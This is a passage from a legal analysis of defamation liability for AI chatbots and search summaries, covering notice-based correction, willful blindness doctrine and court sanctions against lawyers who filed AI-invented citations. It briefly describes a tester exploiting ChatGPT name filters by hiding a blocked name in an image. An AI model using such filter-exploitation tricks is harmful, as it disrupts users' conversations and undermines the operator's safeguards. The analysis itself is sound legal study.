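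In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go forward. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene must prove actual malice. On October 14, Keene filed an amended complaint with more recent examples. He alleges that an Overview on June 15, 2026 again described him as serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina. Other Overviews that year called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin." Keene says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. He argues that Google's failure to correct the errors over seventeen months shows actual malice or reckless disregard. Google had not yet responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it in mid-October.

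The Butner statement is the most useful to Keene because it repeats the substance of what he complained about more than a year earlier, with a location added. His 2025 complaints would do much less to show that anyone at Google doubted the "kingpin" statement, which is a different accusation. Whether a drug business is large enough to make someone a kingpin may also be partly a matter of opinion, whereas anyone can check whether a man is in prison.

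If Google did apologize, Keene has evidence Starbuck so far lacks that someone at Google read a complaint and accepted that the statement was wrong. Keene would still need to show who wrote the apology and whether that person, or anyone who learned of the error from them, was responsible for the Overviews. The alleged wording also helps Google a little, because an engineer who does not know why an error happened may still honestly believe that a fix has worked, and that belief is inconsistent with serious doubts.

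In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a plaintiff from using a developer's later repair of a model to prove that the developer was at fault for an earlier injury. The plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the developer denies it. The rule does not cover a plain admission that a statement was false, including one made in an apology. Even so, a company that admits an error and stops it is in a much better position than one that admits the error and lets it continue.

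### Complaints that the company cannot easily check

Some complaints are harder to check than Keene's. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a suit by a man named Grybniak over output from Google and X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company. The output stated that a federal court had ruled that he committed securities fraud. Grybniak says that his only case was a civil one, which he resolved without admitting anything. It involved a rule about registering securities and two provisions that require only negligence. He alleges that the statements continued after he told both companies about the error.

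A reviewer can confirm in minutes that Pruitt has no criminal record, but would need to understand securities law to decide whether "fraud" is a false description of what Grybniak did. The companies' lawyers might read the same documents and honestly conclude that the description is substantially true, which would defeat actual malice even if they were wrong. Notice is the strongest evidence of actual malice when the falsehood is simple and the complaint includes a document that disproves it.

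### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

In "Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output," published in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, Volokh proposes a general duty based on notice. A company that learns its program is producing a particular false and defamatory statement would have to take reasonable steps to block it, and could be liable for knowing or reckless falsehood if it did not.

The name adapts *notice and takedown*, the system in American copyright law under which a website removes infringing material after a complaint. A website can delete a video, but a language model does not store a false statement as a file in one place, so the company has to intercept the statement when the model produces it.

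The proposal is attractive mainly because it fits existing law. It does not require anyone to predict hallucinations, which OpenAI's expert in *Walters* called nearly impossible, and it does not treat general knowledge that a system makes errors as fault. It also leaves finding the falsehood to the person it describes, who is usually best placed to recognize it. But many victims will never see what a chatbot tells other people about them, so they cannot complain about it.

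A more serious objection is that companies might block true statements. Suppose a contractor did go to prison for fraud and sends a notice denying it. Checking the denial takes an hour of a lawyer's time, while blocking the statement takes almost no effort and removes any risk of a lawsuit. A homeowner who asks about the contractor then doesn't learn about the fraud. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read Section 230 to bar liability based on notice, partly because it thought online services would otherwise simply remove whatever people complained about.

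Copyright law partly addresses this problem by letting the person who posted the video object to its removal. Nobody can object in the same way when a company blocks a chatbot's answer, because the answer has no author and users do not know what they would have read. A company could reduce the danger by asking for documents and blocking only claims it cannot support from a reliable source. Those steps fit the actual malice standard well, because a company that checks a complaint in good faith and finds the statement true has no serious doubts about it.

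German law already gives notice a similar role for ordinary search results. A search engine usually loses its protection only if someone notifies it of a clear violation and it fails to act (UTS, 2026). But in a preliminary ruling in 2026, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court regarded the Overviews as going well beyond a list of links. Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first* reports that an Overview similar in substance appeared on February 10, after the publishers had sent Google a formal legal warning. The case is another example of a false statement recurring after a complaint, though it does not show what anyone at Google believed.

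### Ways to correct a falsehood, and how it comes back

Judging a company's response requires knowing what the company could have done. The quickest measure is a name filter, which is software outside the model that blocks any answer containing the person's name. A filter for "Alan Pruitt" catches every accusation that uses that name, however the chatbot words it, but misses "Al Pruitt," misspellings, and answers that refer to him only as the owner of Pruitt Roofing. It also may not cover other products that use the same model, such as a voice assistant.

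Name filters also affect people other than the complainant. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and David Mayer. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped expose the bribery. Turley, an American law professor, had objected to a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake.

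The filters did not distinguish between these men and others with the same names. A different Brian Hood could not have ChatGPT draft his résumé, and a teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have it sort the class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer who tests language models, showed that someone could also exploit the filters to cut off a conversation by hiding Mayer's name in an image. For Hood and Turley, the filters removed accurate information about their careers along with the falsehoods, which a public figure may consider a poor remedy.

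A narrower filter checks for the accusation as well as the name. It usually has to be another AI model, because it must recognize the same accusation in different words, such as "Pruitt defrauded his insurer" and "Pruitt was convicted of insurance fraud." If the company defines the accusation too narrowly, the filter may let through a claim that Pruitt was convicted of forgery, but if the definition is too broad, it may block "Pruitt has no criminal record," which Pruitt would want people to read.

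Even a good filter lets some accusations through. Suppose users ask about Pruitt 10,000 times, the model accuses him in 30% of its answers, and the filter catches 95% of those accusations. The filter stops 2,850 of the 3,000 accusations, and 150 reach users. A plaintiff could describe the result as 150 defamatory statements after notice, while the company could describe it as a 95% reduction.

Instead of filtering answers, the company can use *grounding*, which has the model search for sources and base its answer on them. Grounding works well when a reliable source exists and the model follows it. The false attribution to Wikipedia that Keene alleges would be a failure of this method. Grounding can also fail if the search returns pages about someone else with the same name, or pages that copied the chatbot's earlier falsehood. If the search finds nothing about a person's criminal record,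 the system needs to abstain, because otherwise the model may guess.

Changing the model itself takes the most work. The developer can train it further on corrected answers until it stops accusing Pruitt. But a model that has learned to answer "Was Alan Pruitt convicted of fraud?" correctly may still include him when a user asks for a list of dishonest roofers. The extra training can also change answers about other people. The correction may disappear when the developer releases a new model, so someone has to test for the falsehood again. The developer of an open model such as Gemma cannot update copies that other people have already downloaded, so notice to whoever runs a copy may be more useful than notice to the developer.

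For an AI Overview, the company can more simply stop showing a summary when users search for the person named in the complaint. The ordinary links stay in place, so users lose some convenience but can still find the underlying sources. It is therefore harder for a search company than for a chatbot company to argue that it had no reasonable way to stop a known falsehood.

A company that responds to notice with a filter that catches most accusations knows that one particular statement is false but does not know whether the chatbot will make it again. Actual malice concerns knowledge of falsity, and defamation law generally treats even a negligent communication as a publication. Read literally, these two rules could make the company liable for any repetition that it could have prevented with reasonable care. A court might well hesitate to call the company reckless if its engineers had worked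 hard on the filter and believed that it would work. *St. Amant* supports that hesitation if they sincerely believed that the statement would not appear again, but the Court had no reason to consider a publisher that is unsure what it will publish.

### A practical test for notice and response

Court decisions support only some parts of a test for judging how a company responded to a complaint. The table separates those parts from inferences a court might reject.

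| Part of the test | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Repetition after notice can support actual malice. | *Starbuck*, but only on a motion to dismiss |
| The plaintiff must show actual malice in the people responsible for the output. | *Sullivan* and *Page*; no ruling settles who these people are at an AI company |
| The notice should identify the particular falsehood. | Inference from *Walters*; *Starbuck* let the claim proceed without knowing what the letters said |
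| Notice of one falsehood covers the same accusation in new words. | Inference |
| The company has a reasonable time to respond. | Inference; no AI ruling sets a deadline |
| An honest attempt at correction counts against recklessness, even if it fails. | Inference from *St. Amant* |

A good notice lets an employee who is new to the matter find the statement and see that it is false. It quotes the output and gives the prompt, the product and the date, preferably with a screenshot. It specifies which part is false and includes proof, such as a court record. It identifies the person well enough to avoid confusion with others of the same name, and it lists any variations of the statement that have already appeared. If a notice about Pruitt mentions fraud, forgery and theft, the company will find it harder to claim later that it had heard only about fraud. A notice that lacks some details still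 has some value, particularly if the company could have found them in its own logs.

The notice should go to the company's official address for such complaints, its legal department and, if possible, the team that runs the product. Sending it to several places increases the chance that someone with authority over the output reads it. Starbuck's exchange with Sonnenberg shows the risk of relying on one contact, because Sonnenberg, by her own account, tried to help and could not. The plaintiff's most valuable document may be an internal message forwarding the complaint to someone who could have stopped the output.

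Newspaper retraction rules give a rough idea of how long a company may take to respond. California's retraction law gives a news publication three weeks after a demand to publish a correction, and a model act for the states allows 45 days. Those periods limit a plaintiff's damages and do not define recklessness. They also concern statements already in print, whereas a chatbot may repeat the accusation every day while the company investigates. It seems reasonable to expect a temporary block within days if the accusation is serious and the proof is clear, and to allow weeks for a lasting correction.

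On this approach, the dates in *Starbuck* matter a lot. The first of the 22 outputs came 14 days after the first letter and two days after the second, when Google might still have been checking. The last came 78 days after the first letter. If both outputs repeated a statement the letters had identified, the later one would be much stronger evidence of recklessness. Keene's Butner statement came more than a year after his first complaint, which is too long to attribute to a review.

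Records of a good-faith response show who read the complaint and when, what they concluded and what they changed. They should also show how the company tried to reproduce the output, because one or two attempts prove little. If a chatbot makes the accusation in 2% of its answers, there is about an 82% chance that it won't appear in ten attempts, and about a 98% chance that it will appear at least once in 200. A company that closes a complaint after ten answers without the accusation may be careless, but its staff may honestly believe that the problem is gone.

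After any fix, the company should run the same tests again, wording the question in different ways, and repeat them after each new model release. If 300 representative attempts produce no accusation, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Even if the accusation later reappeared, staff who had relied on such a result would have a good answer to a claim of recklessness until they found out.

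Some records suggest recklessness, such as a ticket that a reviewer closes without action after agreeing that the accusation is false, or a message in which a manager decides that a filter is not worth the lost traffic. The cost of a fix would not be a defense to actual malice. If no narrower measure works, a company that runs its own chatbot can still have it decline to answer questions about the person.

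A lack of records is harder to interpret. It may mean that nobody read the complaint, which suggests negligence and makes actual malice difficult to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Plaintiffs should therefore ask the company early to preserve its complaint tickets, output logs and filter settings, since routine deletion could remove the only evidence of who knew about the complaint.

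## Testing for willful blindness

A company may have no record of an error because someone there deliberately avoided creating one. Suppose a manager at the developer is almost certain that the chatbot invents criminal convictions, and cancels the test that would confirm it. The manager can later testify truthfully that no test showed a problem. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, which began in criminal law, a court can treat the manager as having known. In a defamation case, a jury can also infer actual malice from a publisher's purposeful avoidance of the truth.

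### How deliberate ignorance came to count as knowledge

English courts had firmly established the doctrine by the end of the nineteenth century. In the United States, a federal judge told a jury in 1882 that it was a "great misapprehension" to think people could close their eyes to all sources of information and then plead that they had seen nothing.

In the 1970s the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the idea of willful blindness to the case of Charles Jewell, who had driven into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment of his car. Jewell testified that he did not know the marijuana was there. Other evidence suggested that he knew about the compartment, had reason to think it held marijuana, and avoided checking so that he could deny responsibility if the authorities found the drugs. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict if Jewell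 was ignorant only because of a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth."

In *United States v. Jewell*, Judge Browning (1976) upheld the instruction for a divided court. He reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people commonly say they know things they are not quite certain of. He relied on the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute that treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction based on *Jewell*, keeps that exception and also excludes defendants who were "simply negligent, careless, or foolish."

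### The two-part test in *Global-Tech*

The Supreme Court defined willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a patent case. SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, copied everything but its cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its version in the United States. It did not tell the lawyer that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer did not infringe any patent he had found. Pentalpha then supplied fryers to American companies, and SEB sued it for inducing them to infringe the patent.

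The Court held that this claim requires knowledge that the sales infringe a patent. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Pentalpha learned that SEB had sued one of its customers. But the Court accepted willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. Writing for eight justices, Justice Alito set out two requirements: the defendant must personally believe it highly probable that a fact is true, and must act deliberately to avoid finding out.

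Both requirements separate willful blindness from recklessness. The Court described a reckless defendant as one who "merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk." The lower court had held Pentalpha liable for deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may be well below a high probability, and because people can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant.

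SEB won anyway, because its evidence met the stricter test. Pentalpha had researched the market and evidently thought the fryer's technology valuable enough to copy. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. The Court found Pentalpha's silence toward its own lawyer even more telling, because it could think of no motive for the silence except to create "plausible deniability" in case of a lawsuit.

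Justice Kennedy, who had also dissented in *Jewell* as an appeals judge, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge, because someone can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. He would have let juries treat avoidance as evidence of actual knowledge, but not as a substitute for it. He also doubted that the willfully blind are always as culpable as those who know, and gave the example of a defense lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying on the witness stand.

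The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the Supreme Court had never applied willful blindness in a civil patent case before *Global-Tech*, and that the ruling could affect every federal crime that requires knowledge. *Global-Tech* did not concern defamation, for which a separate case addresses avoidance of the truth.

### What the newspaper avoided in *Harte-Hanks*

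That case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton* (1989). In 1983 Daniel Connaughton ran for municipal judge in Hamilton, Ohio, against an incumbent whom the local *Journal News* supported. A week before the election, the paper printed Alice Thompson's accusation that Connaughton had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida for helping him expose bribery at the incumbent's court.

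Thompson had assured the paper that her sister, Patsy Stephens, would confirm the story. The managing editor sent reporters to interview every witness to the conversations except Stephens. All six people they interviewed, including Connaughton, denied the accusation. The paper had also asked Connaughton for his tapes of an interview with Stephens at which Thompson was present. He provided them, but nobody listened to them before publication. Jim Blount, the editorial director, testified that other people had told the paper the tapes were "junk" as evidence. By the time of the trial, almost two years later, he had heard 15 minutes of the two and a half hours.

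The omissions mattered because either source could have exposed the story as false. The tapes would have shown whether Connaughton kept switching off the recorder and asking leading questions, as Thompson claimed. Stephens was even more important because the editors could have dismissed denials from Connaughton's supporters as loyalty, but a denial from the witness Thompson herself had named would have quickly ended the story.

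The jury found actual malice and awarded Connaughton $5,000 in compensatory and $195,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It repeated that failure to investigate does not establish actual malice on its own, but held that "the purposeful avoidance of the truth is in a different category." The editors' omissions supported a finding of purposeful avoidance because the editors already had strong reasons to doubt Thompson. These included the six denials, the improbability of her most serious charge, and her recorded answers, which were hesitant and sometimes did not respond to the questions.

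Without this kind of evidence, even a skeptical investigator who fails to check may not have acted with actual malice. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Reliance on Responsible Source Negates Actual Malice* describes Dongguk University's suit against Yale. Carney, who had looked into a disputed fax for Yale, doubted that it was fabricated but never investigated whether it was authentic. The court found no evidence of serious doubts or purposeful avoidance.

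*Harte-Hanks* also limits what a plaintiff can prove by comparing a company with its competitors. Even an extreme departure from professional standards does not establish actual malice, and neither does a desire for profit. A developer that tests less than its competitors in order to save money may be careless without being reckless in the constitutional sense.

In a defamation case, avoidance is most useful to the plaintiff as evidence of doubt when a manager denies having had any. A manager who believes that an accusation is very probably false already has the awareness that *Garrison* requires, whether or not the manager then avoids confirming it. The second part of the *Global-Tech* test, deliberate avoidance, matters more where a law requires knowledge rather than recklessness, as in Jewell's drug case.

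### Five hypothetical acts of avoidance

*Global-Tech* concerned patents and *Harte-Hanks* concerned a newspaper, so they apply to a developer's testing only by analogy. Legal claims and proposals about AI have often emphasized notice rather than willful blindness. Starbuck's complaint alleges that Google "sat back and did nothing, despite knowing" that its AI was still defaming him. *Defamation by AI* proposes moving the actual malice inquiry from algorithms to the people behind them, and increasing developers' liability after they have notice of specific false outputs. Just Security, however, lists willful blindness among the ways to prove a defendant's mental state in crimes involving generative AI.

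The hypothetical examples below assume that Pruitt is a senator and that the manager who approves releases is responsible for the chatbot's statements. A court would also have to decide which fact the manager avoided. Any manager of a chatbot with millions of users must believe that it defames somebody, so if that were the relevant fact, almost every developer would meet the first part of the *Global-Tech* test. *Walters* suggests that the relevant fact should be that the particular answer about Pruitt is false. The examples use a fact between these two in scope, that most of the chatbot's accusations of crime are false, but a court following *Walters* strictly might reject it.

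Suppose the developer tests its chatbot on mathematics, coding and medicine but has never measured its errors about real people. It is doubtful that the developer has the required belief, because a manager who has seen no results may have no view about how often accusations are false. It is also doubtful that the developer has avoided the truth in the required way, because *Global-Tech* requires active efforts to stay ignorant. But people can sometimes avoid learning something just by not asking. In an unpublished, nonbinding ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2016) held that a jury could find deliberate ignorance in a man who asked no questions after strangers offered him $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. They had driven him for hours to a deserted beach at midnight, and a witness said that people in the van had audibly discussed unloading marijuana.

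Pruitt would need similarly suspicious facts. Suppose the developer's previous model had invented most of its accusations, and the manager removed only the questions about real people from the new model's test plan. That would look much like sending reporters to interview every witness except Stephens.

Ending a test early is usually stronger evidence of willful blindness than never starting one. Suppose engineers plan to check 1,000 accusations, 40 of the first 50 turn out to be false, and the manager stops the test. If the 50 are a representative sample, the true rate of false accusations is probably between 67% and 89%, so a manager who understands the result has the belief that willful blindness requires. The reason for stopping is less clear. A manager who wants to keep the final figure out of the company's records is avoiding the truth, but it is sensible to stop because the first 50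 checks have already shown that the model needs repair, provided the company then repairs it.

A manager who stops testing after three false answers in five has done more to avoid learning the true error rate, but also has less knowledge of it. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%, so Pruitt might prove the deliberate action but not the belief.

If the company discards its complaint logs, the case depends on whether anyone read them first. When a manager reads dozens of complaints about invented convictions and then deletes them, the deletion hides the manager's knowledge from a court but does not prevent the manager from acquiring it. Justice Kennedy recognized in his *Global-Tech* dissent that attempts to eliminate evidence can justify an inference of actual knowledge. If the manager orders the complaints deleted unread, the action is deliberate, but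 it is doubtful that the manager had the required belief unless something, such as the subject lines, had revealed what the complaints contained. Automatically deleting all logs after 30 days does not by itself satisfy either part of the test.

Merely ignoring an available uncertainty signal probably meets neither part of the test. The signal resembles the tapes that nobody at the *Journal News* played, but the tapes recorded one of the meetings in dispute, whereas a detector only estimates whether a detail is invented, and many of the details it flags are true. A company may also have an innocent reason for leaving a detector off, such as the delay it adds to each answer. Pruitt would have a stronger case if a trial of the detector had shown that most flagged accusations were false, and the manager then removed those flags from the screen that staff monitor. The trial would be evidence of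 belief, and removing the flags would be a deliberate action.

A manager who tells staff not to write their findings down may not be willfully blind. If the engineers report aloud that most accusations are false, the manager knows it, and the missing document only makes that knowledge harder to prove. To avoid learning the results, the manager would also have to refuse to hear them. Mosley and Wise (2008), discussing criminal cases against executives, imagine a chief executive who says to the chief financial officer, "Don't tell me too much." Similar words from the manager would be good evidence that the manager was avoiding the results and believed they were bad, since people rarely refuse to hear good news. An order not to write findings down is more ambiguous. A company's lawyers may reasonably ask engineers not to call an output "defamatory" in an email, which is different from forbidding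 them to record an error rate.

Plaintiffs will seldom find an explicit order to avoid the truth, but they may not need one. In a customs case that required clear and convincing evidence, as actual malice does, the U.S. Court of International Trade said the government could prove deliberate ignorance with circumstantial evidence. Changing explanations can be part of that evidence. In *Harte-Hanks*, early testimony described a reporter telephoning Stephens to arrange a meeting, but the newspaper's witnesses eventually agreed that nobody had tried to contact her. A developer would have a similar problem if it gave one reason for canceling a test in internal messages and another in court.

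### When testing creates the evidence

Suppose two developers release equally inaccurate chatbots. One has tested 1,000 accusations of crime and found that 90% were false, while the other has never tested any. Pruitt can use the first company's report to argue that its manager knew the accusation was probably false. He may have no evidence against the second company. Lawyers for either company could reasonably conclude that testing is legally risky.

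The outcome seems especially unfair if the first company acts on its results. Suppose it reduces the share of accusations that are false to 55% before release. It has then done more for people like Pruitt than its competitor has, but its own records still show that an accusation is more likely to be false than true.

The willful blindness doctrine removes part of the competitor's advantage. If the second manager strongly suspects that most accusations are false and avoids testing for that reason, a court can treat the suspicion as knowledge where the law requires knowledge, and a jury in a defamation case can infer serious doubts from the decision not to test. Good test results also support a manager's claim to have honestly believed the answers, and in *Walters* OpenAI benefited from unrebutted evidence of its efforts to reduce errors. The company with the 55% result is in legal danger mainly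 if it releases a feature it knows to be unreliable, and it can avoid that by having the chatbot decline questions about people's criminal records until the answers improve.

But the doctrine applies only to companies that already believe a test would very likely reveal a problem. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that most of the chatbot's accusations are false. That is a good reason to run the test, but 30% is not a high probability, so the manager can cancel the test without being willfully blind. Pruitt would instead have to persuade a jury that the manager's 30% estimate amounted to serious doubts about the answer. The Supreme Court set the threshold high to keep willful blindness distinct from recklessness. A lower threshold would catch more avoidance, but it would also treat ordinary uncertainty as knowledge.

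A company can also remain ignorant without making any decision that a court could identify as avoidance. If it never hires anyone to study its system's errors about real people, its managers may never strongly suspect a problem, and a plaintiff will find no canceled test in discovery. Willful blindness is easier to prove against a company that planned an evaluation and abandoned it than against a company that never planned one.

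If courts follow *Walters* strictly, a high error rate for a whole category will not prove actual malice by itself. Testing would then be less risky than the company's lawyers fear. But the same rule would also protect a company that never tests, so it would give companies no legal reason to start.

A legislature could instead require developers to measure, before each release, how often their systems make false accusations about real people, and to keep the results. Skipping the tests would then break the law, regardless of what the manager suspected. The requirement would need its own penalty, because under *Harte-Hanks* a failure to meet professional standards does not prove actual malice. The test would also need careful design, because a model might do well on questions about celebrities, who appear throughout the training text, but invent convictions for people like the roofer.

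Another possible remedy would protect companies that evaluate their systems in good faith. If courts excluded the test results, companies could test without fear that the results would be used against them, but plaintiffs would lose some of their best evidence. For example, a manager could read that 90% of a chatbot's accusations were false and release it anyway, and a plaintiff could not use the test results to show that the manager knew.

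A conditional protection would reduce that problem. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results out of a lawsuit if it takes appropriate corrective action. A similar rule for AI developers could protect test results only if the company repaired or blocked the unreliable kind of answer within a set time. Legislators would have to decide what counts as a repair, because a reduction from 90% to 55% is a large improvement but would be hard to call a correction.

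Where the Constitution permits it, a negligence standard addresses the disincentive to test more directly, because a court can treat the failure to test as the fault. Writing with physical injury in mind, Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main way for tort law to govern developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots.

Operators also choose whether to look for errors. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether developers or operators should be liable for harm from hallucinations. It finds that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor their systems. A standard based on what the operator knew could discourage that monitoring, because an operator that checks its chatbot's answers will find falsehoods it could otherwise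 have denied knowing about.

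## Judging lawyers, publishers and businesses that pass on AI output

Lawyers who file AI-written briefs gain little by not looking for errors, because court rules require them to check what they sign. Judges have enforced that duty in hundreds of cases, far more than the number that have considered whether a developer was at fault. Lawyers and journalists can also read a sentence before passing it on, so a court need not decide whether someone who doubted a whole class of answers also doubted a particular sentence that nobody saw. Rulings on journalists, customer-service chatbots and government contractors are much rarer than rulings on lawyers.

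### Fault tests for sanctions

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who sincerely trusts a chatbot can break this rule by not checking its output. Courts can sanction lawyers who break the rule, for example with a fine or an order to pay the other side's legal fees.

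The test for sanctions can depend on who seeks them. An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge acting without a request from the opponent need not offer that chance, so the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, requires subjective bad faith in those cases. Courts also have an *inherent power* to punish abuse of their own proceedings. They can use it without relying on a written rule, but they must find bad faith or something equivalent. Appeals courts can also sanction frivolous appeals under Rule 38 of the appellate rules.

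| Power | Fault required | Position of a lawyer who honestly believed a fake case was real |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | Objectively unreasonable conduct | Open to sanctions if the belief was unreasonable |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | Bad faith in the Second Circuit; some judges elsewhere disagree | Safe in the Second Circuit if the lawyer made some real inquiry |
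| Appellate Rule 38 | A frivolous appeal, even an inadvertent one | May have to pay the other side's costs and damages |
| Inherent power | Bad faith or conduct equivalent to it | Usually safe, unless the lawyer made no effort to check |

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known early ruling is *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late under an international treaty. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine." He asked it to argue his side and then to supply cases, which it invented. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so on March 1, 2023, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the paper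 that cited them.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. In April Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching excerpts of the invented opinions and admitting that one case could not be found. The excerpts were visibly defective. One, *Varghese*, began as Susan Varghese's claim over a death and turned into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight. The lawyers did not admit that ChatGPT had produced the cases until May 25.

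Castel was acting on his own initiative, so he had to find bad faith. Schwartz testified that he had never imagined ChatGPT could make up a case. That might have prevented a finding of bad faith, since Castel wrote that sloppy research would have been merely unreasonable. But Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without finding it, had read Avianca's brief, and had understood from the April orders that the judge could not find the cases either. Castel found that Schwartz was therefore aware of a high probability that *Varghese* and another case did not exist, and that he "consciously avoided confirming that fact." This conscious avoidance test closely resembles the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness.

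Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered yes. He first gave this exchange as a reason he had trusted the cases, but later said it had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as further evidence of bad faith.

LoDuca's position is more debatable. He had reviewed the March filing for style without reading any of the cases it cited, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Castel held that while a poor inquiry may be only unreasonable, making none was bad faith, especially since LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. LoDuca had also lied to the court about going on vacation. In defamation law, trust in a colleague with a good record would tend to show an honest belief, and under *St. Amant* a failure to check does not prove actual malice. Rule 11, however,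 imposes a duty to inquire, so Pruitt could not use *Mata* to argue that a newspaper acted with actual malice merely because it checked nothing.

Castel judged each lawyer only by what that lawyer knew, an approach similar to the bring-home requirement. He still held their firm jointly responsible for the $5,000 penalty, because under Rule 11 a firm is normally responsible for its lawyers' violations. He also ordered the lawyers and the firm to write to the judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the fake opinions.

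### Carelessness and bad faith in later rulings

In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama, Anna Manasco, had to decide whether three lawyers at a large firm, Butler Snow, had been worse than reckless. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Matthew Reeves had used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions and verified none of them. William Cranford signed and filed the motions without checking the additions. William Lunsford, who led the team, let his name appear on both. Rule 11 does not cover motions about evidence-gathering, so Manasco could rely only on her inherent power to sanction the lawyers. That power requires bad faith, and her appeals court had held that simple recklessness is not enough.

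She found that all three had gone beyond it. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings from courts and his own firm, which she called "recklessness in the extreme." Cranford and Lunsford did not know that Reeves had used AI, but neither tried to verify the citations. Castel had made a similar distinction in *Mata* between checking badly and not checking at all.

Manasco released the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI in 2023 and required written permission to use it for research. The result in *Mata* was different because Rule 11 makes a firm share responsibility, whereas the inherent power Manasco used required fault by the firm itself. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a similar case, in which a court spared a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but fined the lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee $2,500. After learning that quotations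 in his filing did not exist, he had removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. A good policy can show that a firm took care without showing that anyone followed it.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a brief by Heather Hersh. The court accepted that she had probably not known about the errors when she filed it. It fined her $2,500 for failing to check the brief and for then blaming "publicly available versions of the cases," an explanation it did not believe. It said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. The court added that ignorance of AI's risks is no longer an excuse, if it ever was. That removes much of the defense Schwartz tried in *Mata*, though a lawyer can know the general risk and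 still honestly believe that a particular case is real.

Three weeks later the Sixth Circuit separated slips from fabrications more explicitly. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), it counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs by Van Irion and Russ Egli, excluding typos and sloppy citations. Rule 38 allowed it to order payment of the other side's costs and fees without finding intent, but it wanted to impose sanctions beyond that, which required finding bad faith. Its test for bad faith requires a meritless case, a lawyer who knew or should have known the case was meritless, and an improper purpose.

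The court found an improper purpose partly because the lawyers had sought a result the law did not support. That reasoning alone could apply to nearly any lawyer who relies on a fake case, including one who was only careless. The lawyers' later conduct made the finding easier to defend. When the court asked how the citations had got into the briefs, they gave no explanation and argued that its order was void because a clerk had signed it. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the court fined each lawyer $15,000 and made them pay the opponents' fees and double costs.

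The Tenth Circuit fined Kusmin Amarsingh only $1,000 after she admitted using AI to draft a brief that cited several nonexistent cases, though it also sent its ruling to the disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). These few rulings rest on different rules, so the amounts are not strictly comparable. But judges clearly care how a lawyer responds when the fake cases are discovered. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which the lawyer, challenged over six fake cases, called the problem a formatting error and cited more of them, eventually reaching 23. The fake cases in the opening brief may have been an honest mistake, but that explanation is much less plausible for those filed after the challenge.

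Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language, distinguishes carelessness, which implies haste, from uncritical reliance on a machine, which implies that the lawyer gave up independent judgment. The distinction helps explain why judges punish a lawyer who skips every check more severely than one who misses an error. But it does not match the legal categories exactly, because some lawyers rely uncritically on a tool they sincerely think is accurate, which is careless but not dishonest.

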